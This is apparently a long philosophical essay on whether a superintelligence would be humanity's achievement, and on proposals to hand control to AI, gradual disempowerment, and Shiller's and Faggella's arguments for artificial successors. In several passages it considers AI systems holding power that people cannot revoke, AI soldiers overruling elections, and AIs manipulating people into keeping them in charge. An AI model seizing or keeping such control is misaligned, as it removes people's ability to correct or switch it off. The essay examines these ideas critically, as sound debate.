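The public can't check METR's reasoning very well, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. This dependence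 on what companies choose to release is a general problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such releases as "patchy" and voluntary, and as almost the only evidence there is.

Two Anthropic experiments suggest what people still contribute. In the first, the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

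The other experiment tested judgment. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So in the spring of 2026 the models could often correct a person's mistake but seldom improved on a good decision.

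People can contribute a lot by choosing the problem and recognising a good answer, as a conductor contributes to a concert without playing an instrument. Anthropic quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and observes that machines are taking over the perspiration. Bradford's theory holds that an achievement must be difficult, and that effort is what makes the process difficult. On that theory, the human part looks less like an achievement as machines take over more of the effort.

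The people who first made such machines possible would still deserve credit for that, just as the inventors of the helicopter deserve credit for creating a way to reach a mountain's summit, but not for climbing it. If a superintelligence came from several generations of AI systems that each designed the next, humanity could claim to have started the process, which is a smaller claim than having made the result.

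A company could protect its share of the credit by refusing help from AI, but that would be a strange reason to refuse. Bradford accepts that washing clothes on a washboard is more of an achievement than using a machine, but adds that people usually have better things to do. Humans have good reasons to stay closely involved in AI research, such as catching dangerous mistakes, and these don't depend on who gets the credit.

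### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for cases where a machine helps produce something good and no human deserves much praise. It is the counterpart of what philosophers already called a "responsibility gap", where a machine does something bad and nobody is clearly to blame. They assess a person's achievement by the value of the output, the person's part in causing it, the effort and time they put in, and how voluntary the work was. Automation tends to reduce the first three. For example, warehouse workers who follow a route that an algorithm has planned may run all day, but they no longer do the part of the job that called for thought.

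People who direct machines keep more credit than people who follow a machine's instructions. But Danaher and Nyholm think that even those who direct machines can lose credit, as with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its designers built the program and supervised its use, but it found its own strategies, some of which surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm therefore think the designers were not "in any meaningful sense, responsible" for its particular winning moves.

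This seems right, and it usefully divides the credit for a superintelligence. Its makers could claim the machine, as AlphaGo's designers can claim AlphaGo. If the machine then cured Alzheimer's disease by a method nobody had thought of, or designed a more intelligent machine as its successor, the cure or the successor would be like one of AlphaGo's moves.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to the paper, accepts the paper's concern about meaningful work but argues that its claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. A gap in one area also needn't mean a loss overall, because automation can free people to attempt something harder. Astronomers no longer spend years on calculations by hand, and they have achieved more as a result. But this requires that there be harder things left for people to attempt, and a superintelligence would by definition be better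 than people at almost all the intellectual ones.

Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the number one there was an entity he could not defeat. Other people have reacted differently, and chess is thriving decades after computers overtook the world champion. Bradford's theory supports their reaction, since the existence of helicopters doesn't make climbing any easier for the climber. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, she draws on Bernard Suits's book *The Grasshopper*, in which machines meet every need, all knowledge is available, and people play games because only games still give them obstacles. Achievement would survive in such a world, but few people would be curing diseases or proving theorems that no one else could, so making a superintelligence might be humanity's greatest achievement partly because few later ones could rival it.

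### A cathedral, a Moon landing and a pupil

People who start something often deserve some credit for what others do with it later. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century with the towers unfinished. When work resumed in the nineteenth century, the new builders followed a medieval drawing of the west front. The medieval designers deserve credit for towers they never saw because the later builders carried out their design. If the later builders had put a railway station on the foundations instead, the medieval designers would deserve credit only for solid foundations.

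A superintelligence would resemble the second case more than the first, unless it followed a plan its makers gave it. Most defenders of the mind-children reply don't want that. They hope for minds that will think of things we can't, and nobody can plan those things in advance.

About 400,000 people worked on the Moon landing of 1969, and few of them could have explained the whole project. Each had a limited task, but they all knew the goal they shared. They depended heavily on a computer to guide the spacecraft, but it ran programs that people had written for that purpose, and hardly anyone thinks it deserves the credit. Building the first superintelligence could be a similar achievement, with thousands of people knowingly working toward the same end. But what the machine did afterwards would not be an achievement of this kind, because nobody would have worked it out beforehand.

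Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that AlphaGo's victory "did not feel like a win for humanity" as the Moon landing did. One could answer that humanity's win came earlier, when people built the program that beat Lee Sedol. But they built it in an office, and the whole world could watch Lee lose. A superintelligence would go on defeating people in public long after its makers had finished their work.

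The comparison with a teacher fits best, because a pupil is neither a tool nor a builder following someone else's plans. The chemist Humphry Davy took on Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice with little schooling, as his assistant in 1813. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, two years after Davy's death. Davy deserves credit for seeing what Faraday could become and for training him, and some of that credit grows with what Faraday went on to do. Yet the discovery belongs to Faraday, and it would be odd to say that Davy made it through him.

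This creates a difficulty within the mind-children reply. If artificial minds are mere instruments, the people who use them get the credit for their work, as with a telescope, but then they are not much like children. If they are agents with minds and purposes of their own, the comparison makes more sense, but the credit for their discoveries is theirs. The more worthy the successor, the less of its work its makers can claim. They could still be proud of it, as parents are of a daughter who wins a Nobel Prize, without having made its discoveries themselves.

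### Who is "humanity"?

A few companies, with the help of their investors and suppliers, have been building AI, not humanity as a whole. On Bradford's theory, the value of an achievement comes from the exercise of will and reason, so it belongs mainly to the people who exercised them, which excludes those who only read about new AI systems.

Successionists might answer that nearly everyone helped, because the systems learned from text that many millions of people wrote. But somebody who posted a soup recipe in 2009 neither knew nor intended that it would help train a machine, whereas the men who cut stone for Cologne Cathedral knew what it was for. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that workers can share in a team's achievement if their tasks are a necessary part of producing it, though they fear that this will seem unconvincing to people at the margins. The recipe wasn't necessary, since the system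 would have learned just as well without it.

Many of these people also don't want the product. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In that poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines "not yet" with "never", so it doesn't measure how many would object to a safe superintelligence. The Blue Rose survey comes closer to measuring this, because it covered futures that AI companies regard as success, and most respondents rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. Both polls cover only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

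A defender of the reply can point out that Apollo wasn't popular either. Through most of the 1960s, polls found that a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the cost. The day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families and two mule-drawn wagons to Cape Kennedy to protest the spending. People in other countries had no say in the program. Yet the astronauts left a plaque saying they had come "in peace for all mankind", and most people today would call the landing a human achievement.

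The reply refutes the view that an achievement is human only if most humans agreed to it. When people say that humans have walked on the Moon, they mean that members of our species did it and so showed what the species can do. Building a superintelligence could be a human achievement in that sense even if everyone outside the companies that built it had voted against it.

But this sense of "human" is too thin to make the future *ours* in the sense the mind-children reply requires. For a Kenyan farmer who opposed the project, a superintelligence would be other people's achievement. Apollo also imposed very little on the people who objected to it. They paid some tax, and the astronauts who risked dying had volunteered. A superintelligence could change or end the lives of people who never agreed to its creation. Building it may be an achievement even without their consent, but whether anyone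 has the right to build it depends partly on that consent.

### Achievements that people should not have attempted

The V-2, an ancestor of the rocket that carried the astronauts, shows that something can be wrong to build without being a lesser feat of engineering. In 1944 this German rocket became the first human-made object to reach space. It meets Bradford's conditions as well as anything does, because the work was very difficult and Wernher von Braun and his colleagues knew what they were doing. They were making a weapon to fire at cities, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died while building it. Von Braun later led the development of the Saturn V, which took people to the Moon, but that success doesn't justify the V-2.

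Bradford's own reasoning explains why the greatness of a feat is a weak excuse for the harm it causes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a scientist who wants to cure cancer but ignores all earlier research and turns down all funding to make the task harder. Bradford holds that this would make the cure more of an achievement, but she thinks the scientist would be wrong to do it, because the patients who die in the meantime matter far more than the extra difficulty. By the same reasoning, the glory of building a superintelligence can't justify endangering people who want no part in it.

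## Would humans still be the authors of the future it makes?

Human authorship of the future can mean two things. Authorship by origin means having made the beings who make the future. Continuing authorship means still deciding what happens, or being able to revise it. The builders of a superintelligence could deserve full credit for building it and have no influence on anything that happened afterwards. If it was running the world within days of being switched on, humans would lose continuing authorship but keep authorship by origin forever, because nobody can change who built it.

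The mind-children reply establishes authorship by origin, since humans would have created the superintelligence. The humanist objection, however, is about continuing authorship, which requires humans to keep shaping what happens. Aguirre's chief executive may well have founded the company, but now only clicks "yes, go ahead". The reply therefore works only if authorship by origin brings continuing authorship with it or is a good enough substitute for it.

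### Parents, framers and Cervantes

A woman who taught her daughter to argue and paid for her law degree doesn't decide the cases her daughter hears as a judge. Parents hardly ever mind this, and defenders of the reply can ask why humanity should. But the daughter runs only her own life, and her mother still decides where to live and how to vote. A ruling superintelligence would be more like a son who gets legal control of his healthy parents' house and savings. Even though he is their son and manages both very well, they have good reason to challenge his control in court.

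The men who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 included a procedure for changing it, and Americans have since added 27 amendments. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because he held that the earth belongs to the living. While the framers are the document's authors by origin, Americans today are its continuing authors, even of the clauses they leave alone, because they could change those too.

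This case supports the reply better, because the framers gave their power away on purpose and were right to. But they gave it to a public they belonged to, and those who lived into the next century could still vote. Humans under a superintelligence would be more like the people the framers left out, such as enslaved people and nearly all women, who had to live under the Constitution with no say in changing it.

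Miguel de Cervantes published the first part of *Don Quixote* in 1605, and in 1614 someone calling himself Avellaneda published a sequel. Cervantes had invented the knight, but that didn't make Avellaneda's book his. Because he was still alive, he could respond. In his own second part, published the following year, Don Quixote hears about the false sequel and changes his travel plans to prove it wrong. Cervantes then has him die so that nobody can continue his adventures. A superintelligence would itself decide what happened next, including to the humans who made it, as if Don Quixote had written the sequel and put Cervantes in it.

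Losing control of something you made is often harmless, and sometimes it is the purpose of making it. The loss becomes serious when somebody else also gains control over your own life. Authorship in the sense of having started something may still be worth having, since people take comfort in having founded things, but it doesn't give them a say in what happens next.

### Can the makers build their wishes in?

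Humans might try to keep some control by deciding in advance what the new minds will value, but this leads to a dilemma. If the makers fix those values permanently, the machines will carry out human wishes, but they won't be free minds, and it is odd to call them heirs. If the machines can form values of their own, their deeds will be their own too, as Faraday's discovery was his and not Davy's.

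Fixing the values also preserves authorship only for the people who choose them. If Europeans in 1700 had built their values into machines that then ran the world, people in 1900 would have had to live by the views of 1700 on slavery and the duties of wives. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is "very worried" that AIs will lock in our own century's moral beliefs in the same way.

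But the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Fixing a mind's values can mean giving it its first values or preventing it from ever changing them, and only the second clearly takes away its freedom. Everybody gets their first values from other people, and a man whose parents taught him to be honest can still be honest freely, provided he can question what they taught him.

### Habermas on being designed

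In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a reason to think that design threatens freedom even so. He was writing about human parents who might one day choose their children's genes.

In Habermas's view, you can be the author of your own life only if you can regard your aims as your own and meet other people as equals. Nobody chooses their starting point, but it normally comes from chance rather than another person's plan. Upbringing does involve plans, but it takes place largely in conversation, and a teenager can argue with her parents, reject what they wanted for her or decide that they were right. She can't argue with a genetic programme, because her parents decided on it alone before she could disagree, and she can never make such a decision about them. If she learns that they selected her for musical talent, she may not be able to treat either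 her love of the piano or her dislike of it as entirely hers. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

One objection is that a child doesn't choose the genes she gets by chance either, and that a girl with musical genes can still become a plumber. Habermas was concerned that somebody else's intentions would be built into her, so that she had to work out her life in relation to them. He didn't claim that the genes would force her to play. How much this matters seems to depend on what the parents intended. Choosing a child's genes for good general health leaves her far freer than choosing them for a career as a concert pianist. Patel drew a similar distinction between giving children sound values and planning their careers.

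The argument is stronger for an artificial mind, since its makers influence nearly everything about it. If Habermas was right, the more humans secure their own authorship by designing these minds, the more they damage the minds' authorship. But a superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself, while a girl can't rewrite her genes. It would still judge each change by the values it already had. Training also happens partly in language, and developers can ask a model what it thinks of its instructions, which Habermas might welcome as a kind of conversation. But the model's answers also come from its training, and the company decides whether to act on them.

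His worry also applies to people who would live under a superintelligence. If it planned the schools, work and surroundings of people not yet born, according to its own idea of what they should become, those people would have the same reason as the designed girl to wonder whether their lives were their own.

### Can authorship be shared?

The best answer to the dilemma is that education shapes what people care about, yet their later actions are still their own. Good teachers give pupils values and teach them how to examine those values. If humans did the same for artificial minds, what those minds went on to do would be their own work and partly ours.

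This answer seems right, and it refutes the claim that designed minds must be puppets. It gives less support to the claim that humans would still be authors. Two people writing a book together can each cross out the other's sentences. Humans who had taught a superintelligence everything they knew, but could no longer change any of its decisions, would be more like a schoolteacher whom an author thanks in the preface. To share authorship in the sense the humanist cares about, humans would need some power over future decisions.

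### Government as a service

Supporters of handover, who would put aligned AI systems in positions of control for the sake of humans, think people can do without much of that power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Teslo's estimate that some version of this view is held by 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety outside the major companies, and by a larger share of those in core roles at these companies. The estimate is one person's impression after three weeks in San Francisco, not a survey result.

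Scott Alexander's case for handover is that government is a service. He thinks people resist handover because they see the state as the expression of a people, with one of their own at the top. On the liberal view he prefers, the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals. It supplies order, coordination and redistribution much as a city supplies rubbish collection, and if robots turn out to do any of these jobs better than humans, people should let them. He describes five possible arrangements, in order from weakest to strongest:

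1. **Kemalist AI.** AI soldiers are loyal to democracy itself and not to any official. Alexander reasons that would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey them, and that AI will remove this safeguard by replacing both.
2. **President Claude.** A constitutional amendment allows an AI to run for president. Voters choose it because it is wiser and more honest than the human candidates and closer to their own opinions.
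3. **Parliament of Angels.** Each citizen has an AI representative that has learned that person's politics. It negotiates with everyone else's representatives and votes as the citizen would vote with more time and knowledge. The citizen can overrule it.
4. **Night Watchman.** One version of this idea, which *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes, is a superintelligence that prevents wars but leaves ordinary murders to national authorities. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia off, and if that failed it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.
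5. **God.** People build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit", in words of Alexander's that Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*.

This order isn't quite right for anyone who cares about continuing authorship, because the Parliament of Angels leaves people with more control than Kemalist AI. Citizens can overrule their representatives, but not an army that has decided democracy is in danger. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. President Claude could lose the next election, but only if the AI soldiers accepted the result.

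Alexander is right that people should judge services by how good they are, but governments also decide which services to provide. Refuse collectors don't decide whether a piece of land becomes a landfill or a park, and residents can want to make that decision without being nationalists. Alexander asks white Americans who voted for Barack Obama whether they care about having a president who resembles them. They might answer that they don't, but that they cared about being able to vote him out.

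He could reply that an ordinary citizen has almost no influence on such choices now. Someone who lives under a corrupt government might well gain more control over her own life from an honest AI than she lost by giving up one vote among millions. I see no good answer to this if all that matters is authorship of one's own life. But many people also want a share, even a tiny one, in deciding what their society becomes. Teslo is one of them, and she asks what democracy would mean under handover and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Amodei is another, at least publicly. Castro reports a post in which he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

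### Handing over to minds that change theirs

Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI and expects it to have three advantages over people. AIs could be more virtuous, because their makers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be more intelligent, and they could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to do more than provide a good service, though. They should also be "reflective", meaning that they revise their values in response to moral arguments.

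The argument for wanting reflective AIs is that a great deal might depend on getting ethics right. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures: one that follows the correct values, one that follows a fair compromise among reasonable moral theories, and one that follows no particular values, much like today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. If so, a future in which humans carry on much as they do today would have less than 1% of the value it could have had. The guesses are very speculative, but someone who accepted them would think human control sacrifices an enormous amount of value.

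Before handing over, people should look for six things:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims,
- a talent for philosophy and a real interest in it,
- willingness to go on changing their values,
- consistent preferences that change only for good reasons,
- far greater intelligence than ours before they make most decisions,
- a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company.

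The first and third conditions are hard to meet together. Tests can give people evidence about what an AI values on the day of the handover, but much less about what it will value after the equivalent of ten thousand years of moral philosophy. The reason for choosing a reflective AI is that nobody can predict where its reflection will lead.

Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to other people, though voters can dismiss their representatives. The essay also suggests that handover could happen through giving political rights to digital minds, which would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. This would fit liberal principles if the minds have interests that count. But one person, one vote works partly because nobody can win an election by copying themselves, so advocates of digital voting rights will need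 a rule about copying.

The clearest conflict with human authorship comes in an example about population. Some moral theories imply that an enormous number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy ones, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog expects that humans in control probably wouldn't create such a world even if they learned that they ought to, and treats this as a reason to doubt human control. Alexander's AI officials would help people get what they want, but these AIs might do something that people had rejected after hearing the arguments for it.

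Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise, under which human values govern the region around Earth while AIs use distant parts of space to produce as much value as possible. Humans would then keep shaping only a very small part of the future. It might be the only part that most of them care about, but they would still rely on the AIs to keep the bargain.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose their influence without deciding to give it up, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do all the work, a state can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and has much less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence the laws, which makes it harder for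 citizens to use the laws against them.

All of this could happen without a machine disobeying, as in Ball's story of companies that stop relying on human managers. Parekh hopes for billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two running everything. That would prevent a single AI from taking over, but competition among billions of AIs could still push people aside.

People could lose continuing authorship while their institutions look the same from outside. KunYuan, the founder of a small AI company in Singapore, describes organisations full of people in the position of Aguirre's chief executive. They still sign and take responsibility for decisions after AI has defined the problem, selected the evidence and ranked the options. He doesn't measure how often this happens, but anyone who has accepted the first route a navigation app suggested will recognise the pattern.

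Optimists about gradual disempowerment point to the aristocracy, which lost power during the Industrial Revolution while its members mostly went on living well. On their view, humans could keep their property under the law and trade with AIs, as retired people today live on savings. Ball similarly allows in *The Silent Consensus* that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard.

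The comparison with aristocrats is a good answer to the fear that disempowerment must make people poor, but it doesn't answer the objection about authorship. Suppose humans and AIs each own half of the world's capital and reinvest everything they earn. Human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 10%, because the AIs are better investors. After 50 years humans are more than eleven times as rich, but their share of the world's capital has fallen from 50% to about 9%. If their influence depends on that share, they no longer decide much.

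Even humans' comfort depends on the law protecting their property. Retired people have that protection partly because they vote, and because workers expect to retire one day. Superintelligent AIs would not expect to become human, so they would not share the workers' reason for protecting human property.

Few people miss the rule of the aristocracy, in part because aristocrats were ruling other people. If artificial minds have interests that count, humans may have no better right to rule them than dukes had to rule farm labourers. But that would be an argument for letting AIs control their own lives, not ours.

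### Could people take control back?

In the early Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator in an emergency. The dictator had nearly unlimited power for up to six months and then returned to ordinary life. This revocable handover of power worked for a long time. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The legions were loyal to him, and senators who wanted their power back killed him because they found no other way to recover it.

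A right to take control back is therefore worth little without the power to use it. If AI systems ran the army, the electricity supply and the banks, a vote to dismiss them would take effect only if they let it. Some people who expect a handover think that well-meaning AIs would return control, either once an emergency was over or because they concluded that the handover had been a mistake. That could happen, but until it did, humans would not have power, because getting it back would depend on the AIs' agreement.

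They would also need to remember how to govern. People learn to judge plans by making them, and after a generation of AI government there might be nobody left who had made any. The better the AIs governed, the less people would notice the loss of skill. Pilots have a small version of this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. Airlines lose little when pilots fly by hand, but a country that wanted its people to stay in practice would have to let them make some important decisions that the AIs would make better.

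A handover would leave continuing authorship intact if people could switch the AIs off, knew how to run things without them, and the AIs didn't manipulate them into never wanting to. Similarly, a patient who follows her doctor's advice for twenty years is still in charge of her treatment if she understands roughly what is going on and could leave at any time.

An irrevocable handover is different, even if people choose it freely. A much wiser humanity might debate the question for a century and then agree, almost unanimously, to give up control for good. That decision would be fully human, but people would never make another one like it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up every future use of it. His argument is open to doubt for individuals, who perhaps have a right to make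 terrible bargains. It is stronger for humanity, because most of the people bound by the decision would be born after it and would never have agreed to it.

A handover that happened soon would fall far short of even this. An employee of a major AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, which he believed nobody could now prevent. Agreeing to something because it seems unavoidable is hardly choosing it. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes how Anthropic brought together around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. They could suggest changes to how the AI behaves, but the article argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such a technology at all.

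### "Never" or "not yet"?

Continuing authorship is a better argument for delaying superintelligence than for never building it. If one generation declines to build it, the next can still do so, but once it is built, later generations may have no choice. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt. But a ban that later generations could not lift would also take a decision away from them. Someone who cares about continuing authorship can refuse for as long as she lives and try to persuade her grandchildren to refuse too, but she can't consistently wish to bind them. To argue that superintelligence should never be built, she would need a different reason, such as that human self-rule is worth keeping even if humans would wisely choose to give it up.

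Waiting also has drawbacks. Bentham's Bulldog worries that trying to prevent handover in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to cure diseases has to count the people who will die of those diseases during the wait.

If Aguirre is right that nobody can control a mind far beyond their own, nobody could revoke a handover to one either, however wise they were or however carefully they wrote the contract. Revocable handover would then be possible only with systems that aren't too far ahead of the people using them. OpenAI now takes roughly this position. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI accepts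 that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

It is unclear how to measure the gap. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, and this hasn't given them control, so perplexity alone can't show how far a system exceeds people in the abilities that matter for control. Comparing one model with the next is easier and may be all that the first limits require.

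In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any such middle course would last. He dislikes handover, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want handover, but they have nothing better to offer and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work it out. If he is right, a company can't promise both to build minds far superior to ours and to keep humans in control of them.

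In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reprints, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow". On this view, the limits depend on the gap between people and their machines, so people could go further if they became more capable themselves. If they didn't, and safety research never closed the gap, the limits could stay in place indefinitely without anyone having decided to make them permanent.

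## If artificial minds were better than ours, should they replace us?

Someone could accept that humans would not control a superintelligence's future and still welcome that future. If the new minds were better than ours, the world might be better with them in our place. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial creatures with better lives.

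### Shiller's argument

In outline, his argument is:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love and enjoy a mathematical proof.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
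4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could turn the same land, energy and materials into much better lives than humans can.
5. So once such creatures are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and argues for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a belief most people hold, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This belief is harder to explain than it looks. A decision to go on burning coal affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in a century the world will contain different people than it would have otherwise. If their lives are worth living, the decision hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem.

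Most people still think the decision would be wrong. The reason must be that it produces a badly off population when a better-off one was possible. That is also a reason to produce an even better-off population when people can, and Shiller sees no principled way to accept the reason in the first case and reject it in the second. He adds that almost every large policy does both good and harm in the distant future, so governments could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

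This is a good reply to people who think we owe future generations nothing except to avoid harming them. But the principle applies only when we would give up comparatively little, and extinction seems like a lot to give up. Shiller imagines a gentle version, in which each generation is smaller than the last or people raise artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He rules out force and suicide, and he would let anyone who wanted natural children have them. He claims only that doing this would be "the good and decent thing", and leaves open whether people have a duty to do any of it.

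If everyone is free to have children, humanity will go extinct only if practically everyone declines, because one community that kept having children would keep the species going. For people who badly want children and grandchildren, giving them up is a significant sacrifice.

The second step also looks more doubtful than it did in 2017. Developers train a system on a large amount of human writing, including its cruelty, and then try to correct the faults they notice, rather than selecting its traits one at a time. This doesn't refute Shiller's conclusion, which applies only once people can design much better lives, but it may delay that point.

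### His answers to three objections

Some people think human life is good partly because it is hard. Shiller accepts that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, citing Bradford's work on achievement. But designers could give artificial creatures obstacles too, even gambling problems or neurotic insecurities about love. Evolution selected for survival, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had given humans exactly the amount of hardship that makes a life best.

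Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair one that nobody designed, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. Scott Alexander gives some evidence for the first point in *Should The Future Be Human?*. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects people who merge with AI to fall behind pure AI in the same way. But this evidence is about performance, while Shiller's argument is about well-being, and an enhanced human could have a wonderful life even if AI always performed better.

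The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity and deserve preservation as giant pandas do. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who mostly share the same kind of body and similar goals. He adds that people could return part of the Earth to its natural state, but this fits awkwardly with one of his footnotes, where he says it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life because there is so much suffering in nature. He also allows that a "token number" of humans could survive in small communities to preserve diversity.

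Shiller invites anyone who still disagrees to say which assumption is false. They could deny that people can make artificial minds, or that people could ever know they had made them. They could hold that human beings have some value that nothing else can replace, or that we owe future generations little. Shiller finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could know we had made artificial minds, but warns that people who rely on this doubt haven't answered the moral question, and may have to face it if the science improves.

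### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, puts less weight on well-being. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, one of his 2025 symposiums was based on the idea that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide where life goes next. Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella has also described the worthy successor as exceeding all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". He presumably wants the successor to be conscious too, since he speaks of AI carrying on the flame of consciousness.

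Faggella calls what should grow "potentia", a Latin word for power that the philosopher Spinoza used for a thing's power to act and to go on existing. Faggella seems to mean something similar, the whole range of abilities by which life survives and spreads. He said on Sutner's podcast that keeping the "torch of life" alight would take a post-human intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps "escape into other dimensions".

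Moral value doesn't follow from the abilities, although the word "subsequently" suggests that it does. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years without becoming more valuable than people, and the paperclip maximiser would exceed humanity in all three abilities. Also requiring consciousness would rule out the paperclip maximiser, but not a conscious tyrant who lives forever and conquers the galaxy.

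One sympathetic reader takes potentia to mean that life grows more complex in a way that respects individual people. On this reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, including how democratic and centralised it should be, and he doesn't presuppose that AI will replace humanity. This theory is more attractive, but its moral force comes mostly from respect for individuals, which would protect humans from replacement. Faggella's invitation to the symposium also said the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

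He thinks human rule can't last anyway, and calls the hope that it will last the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". On the podcast he predicted that humanity would probably "fade out" soon after artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. He doubted that we would have much control, but thought we could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

He is probably right that humans won't run things in their present form forever, since no species has stayed the same for a billion years. But that doesn't show that they should stop this century. His forecast that humans will quickly fade out needs an argument like Sutton's, which relies on doubtful claims about coordination and power. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his project, because people with enough control to choose a worthy successor may also have enough to delay the choice.

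### Better in what way?

"Better" can mean more capable, wiser, happier or more moral, and a being could be better in one of these ways and worse in another. Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, differ on what it means. His interview with the philosopher Peter Singer is titled *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, which suggests happiness. The notes to another episode describe the successor as a whole civilisation becoming wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly, so this successor wouldn't replace anybody.

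Greater capability is only as good as the purpose it serves. Greater wisdom is perhaps good in itself, but it is a reason to ask for a being's advice, and people can take advice without giving up their place in the world.

Happiness gives a more direct reason for replacement, because the resources that support less happy lives could support happier ones instead. But if only pleasure counts, the best successors might be an enormous number of simple machines that feel only bliss. One of Alexander's readers was willing to accept this. Another replied that joy is a measure of what is good, not the good itself, so filling the universe with joy machines would be like filling a hospital with thermometers that all read 37 degrees. Shiller's successors avoid this problem, since he expects them to write novels and care about each other. But if a good life depends on many different things, it is much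 harder to show that a very strange being's life is better than a human's.

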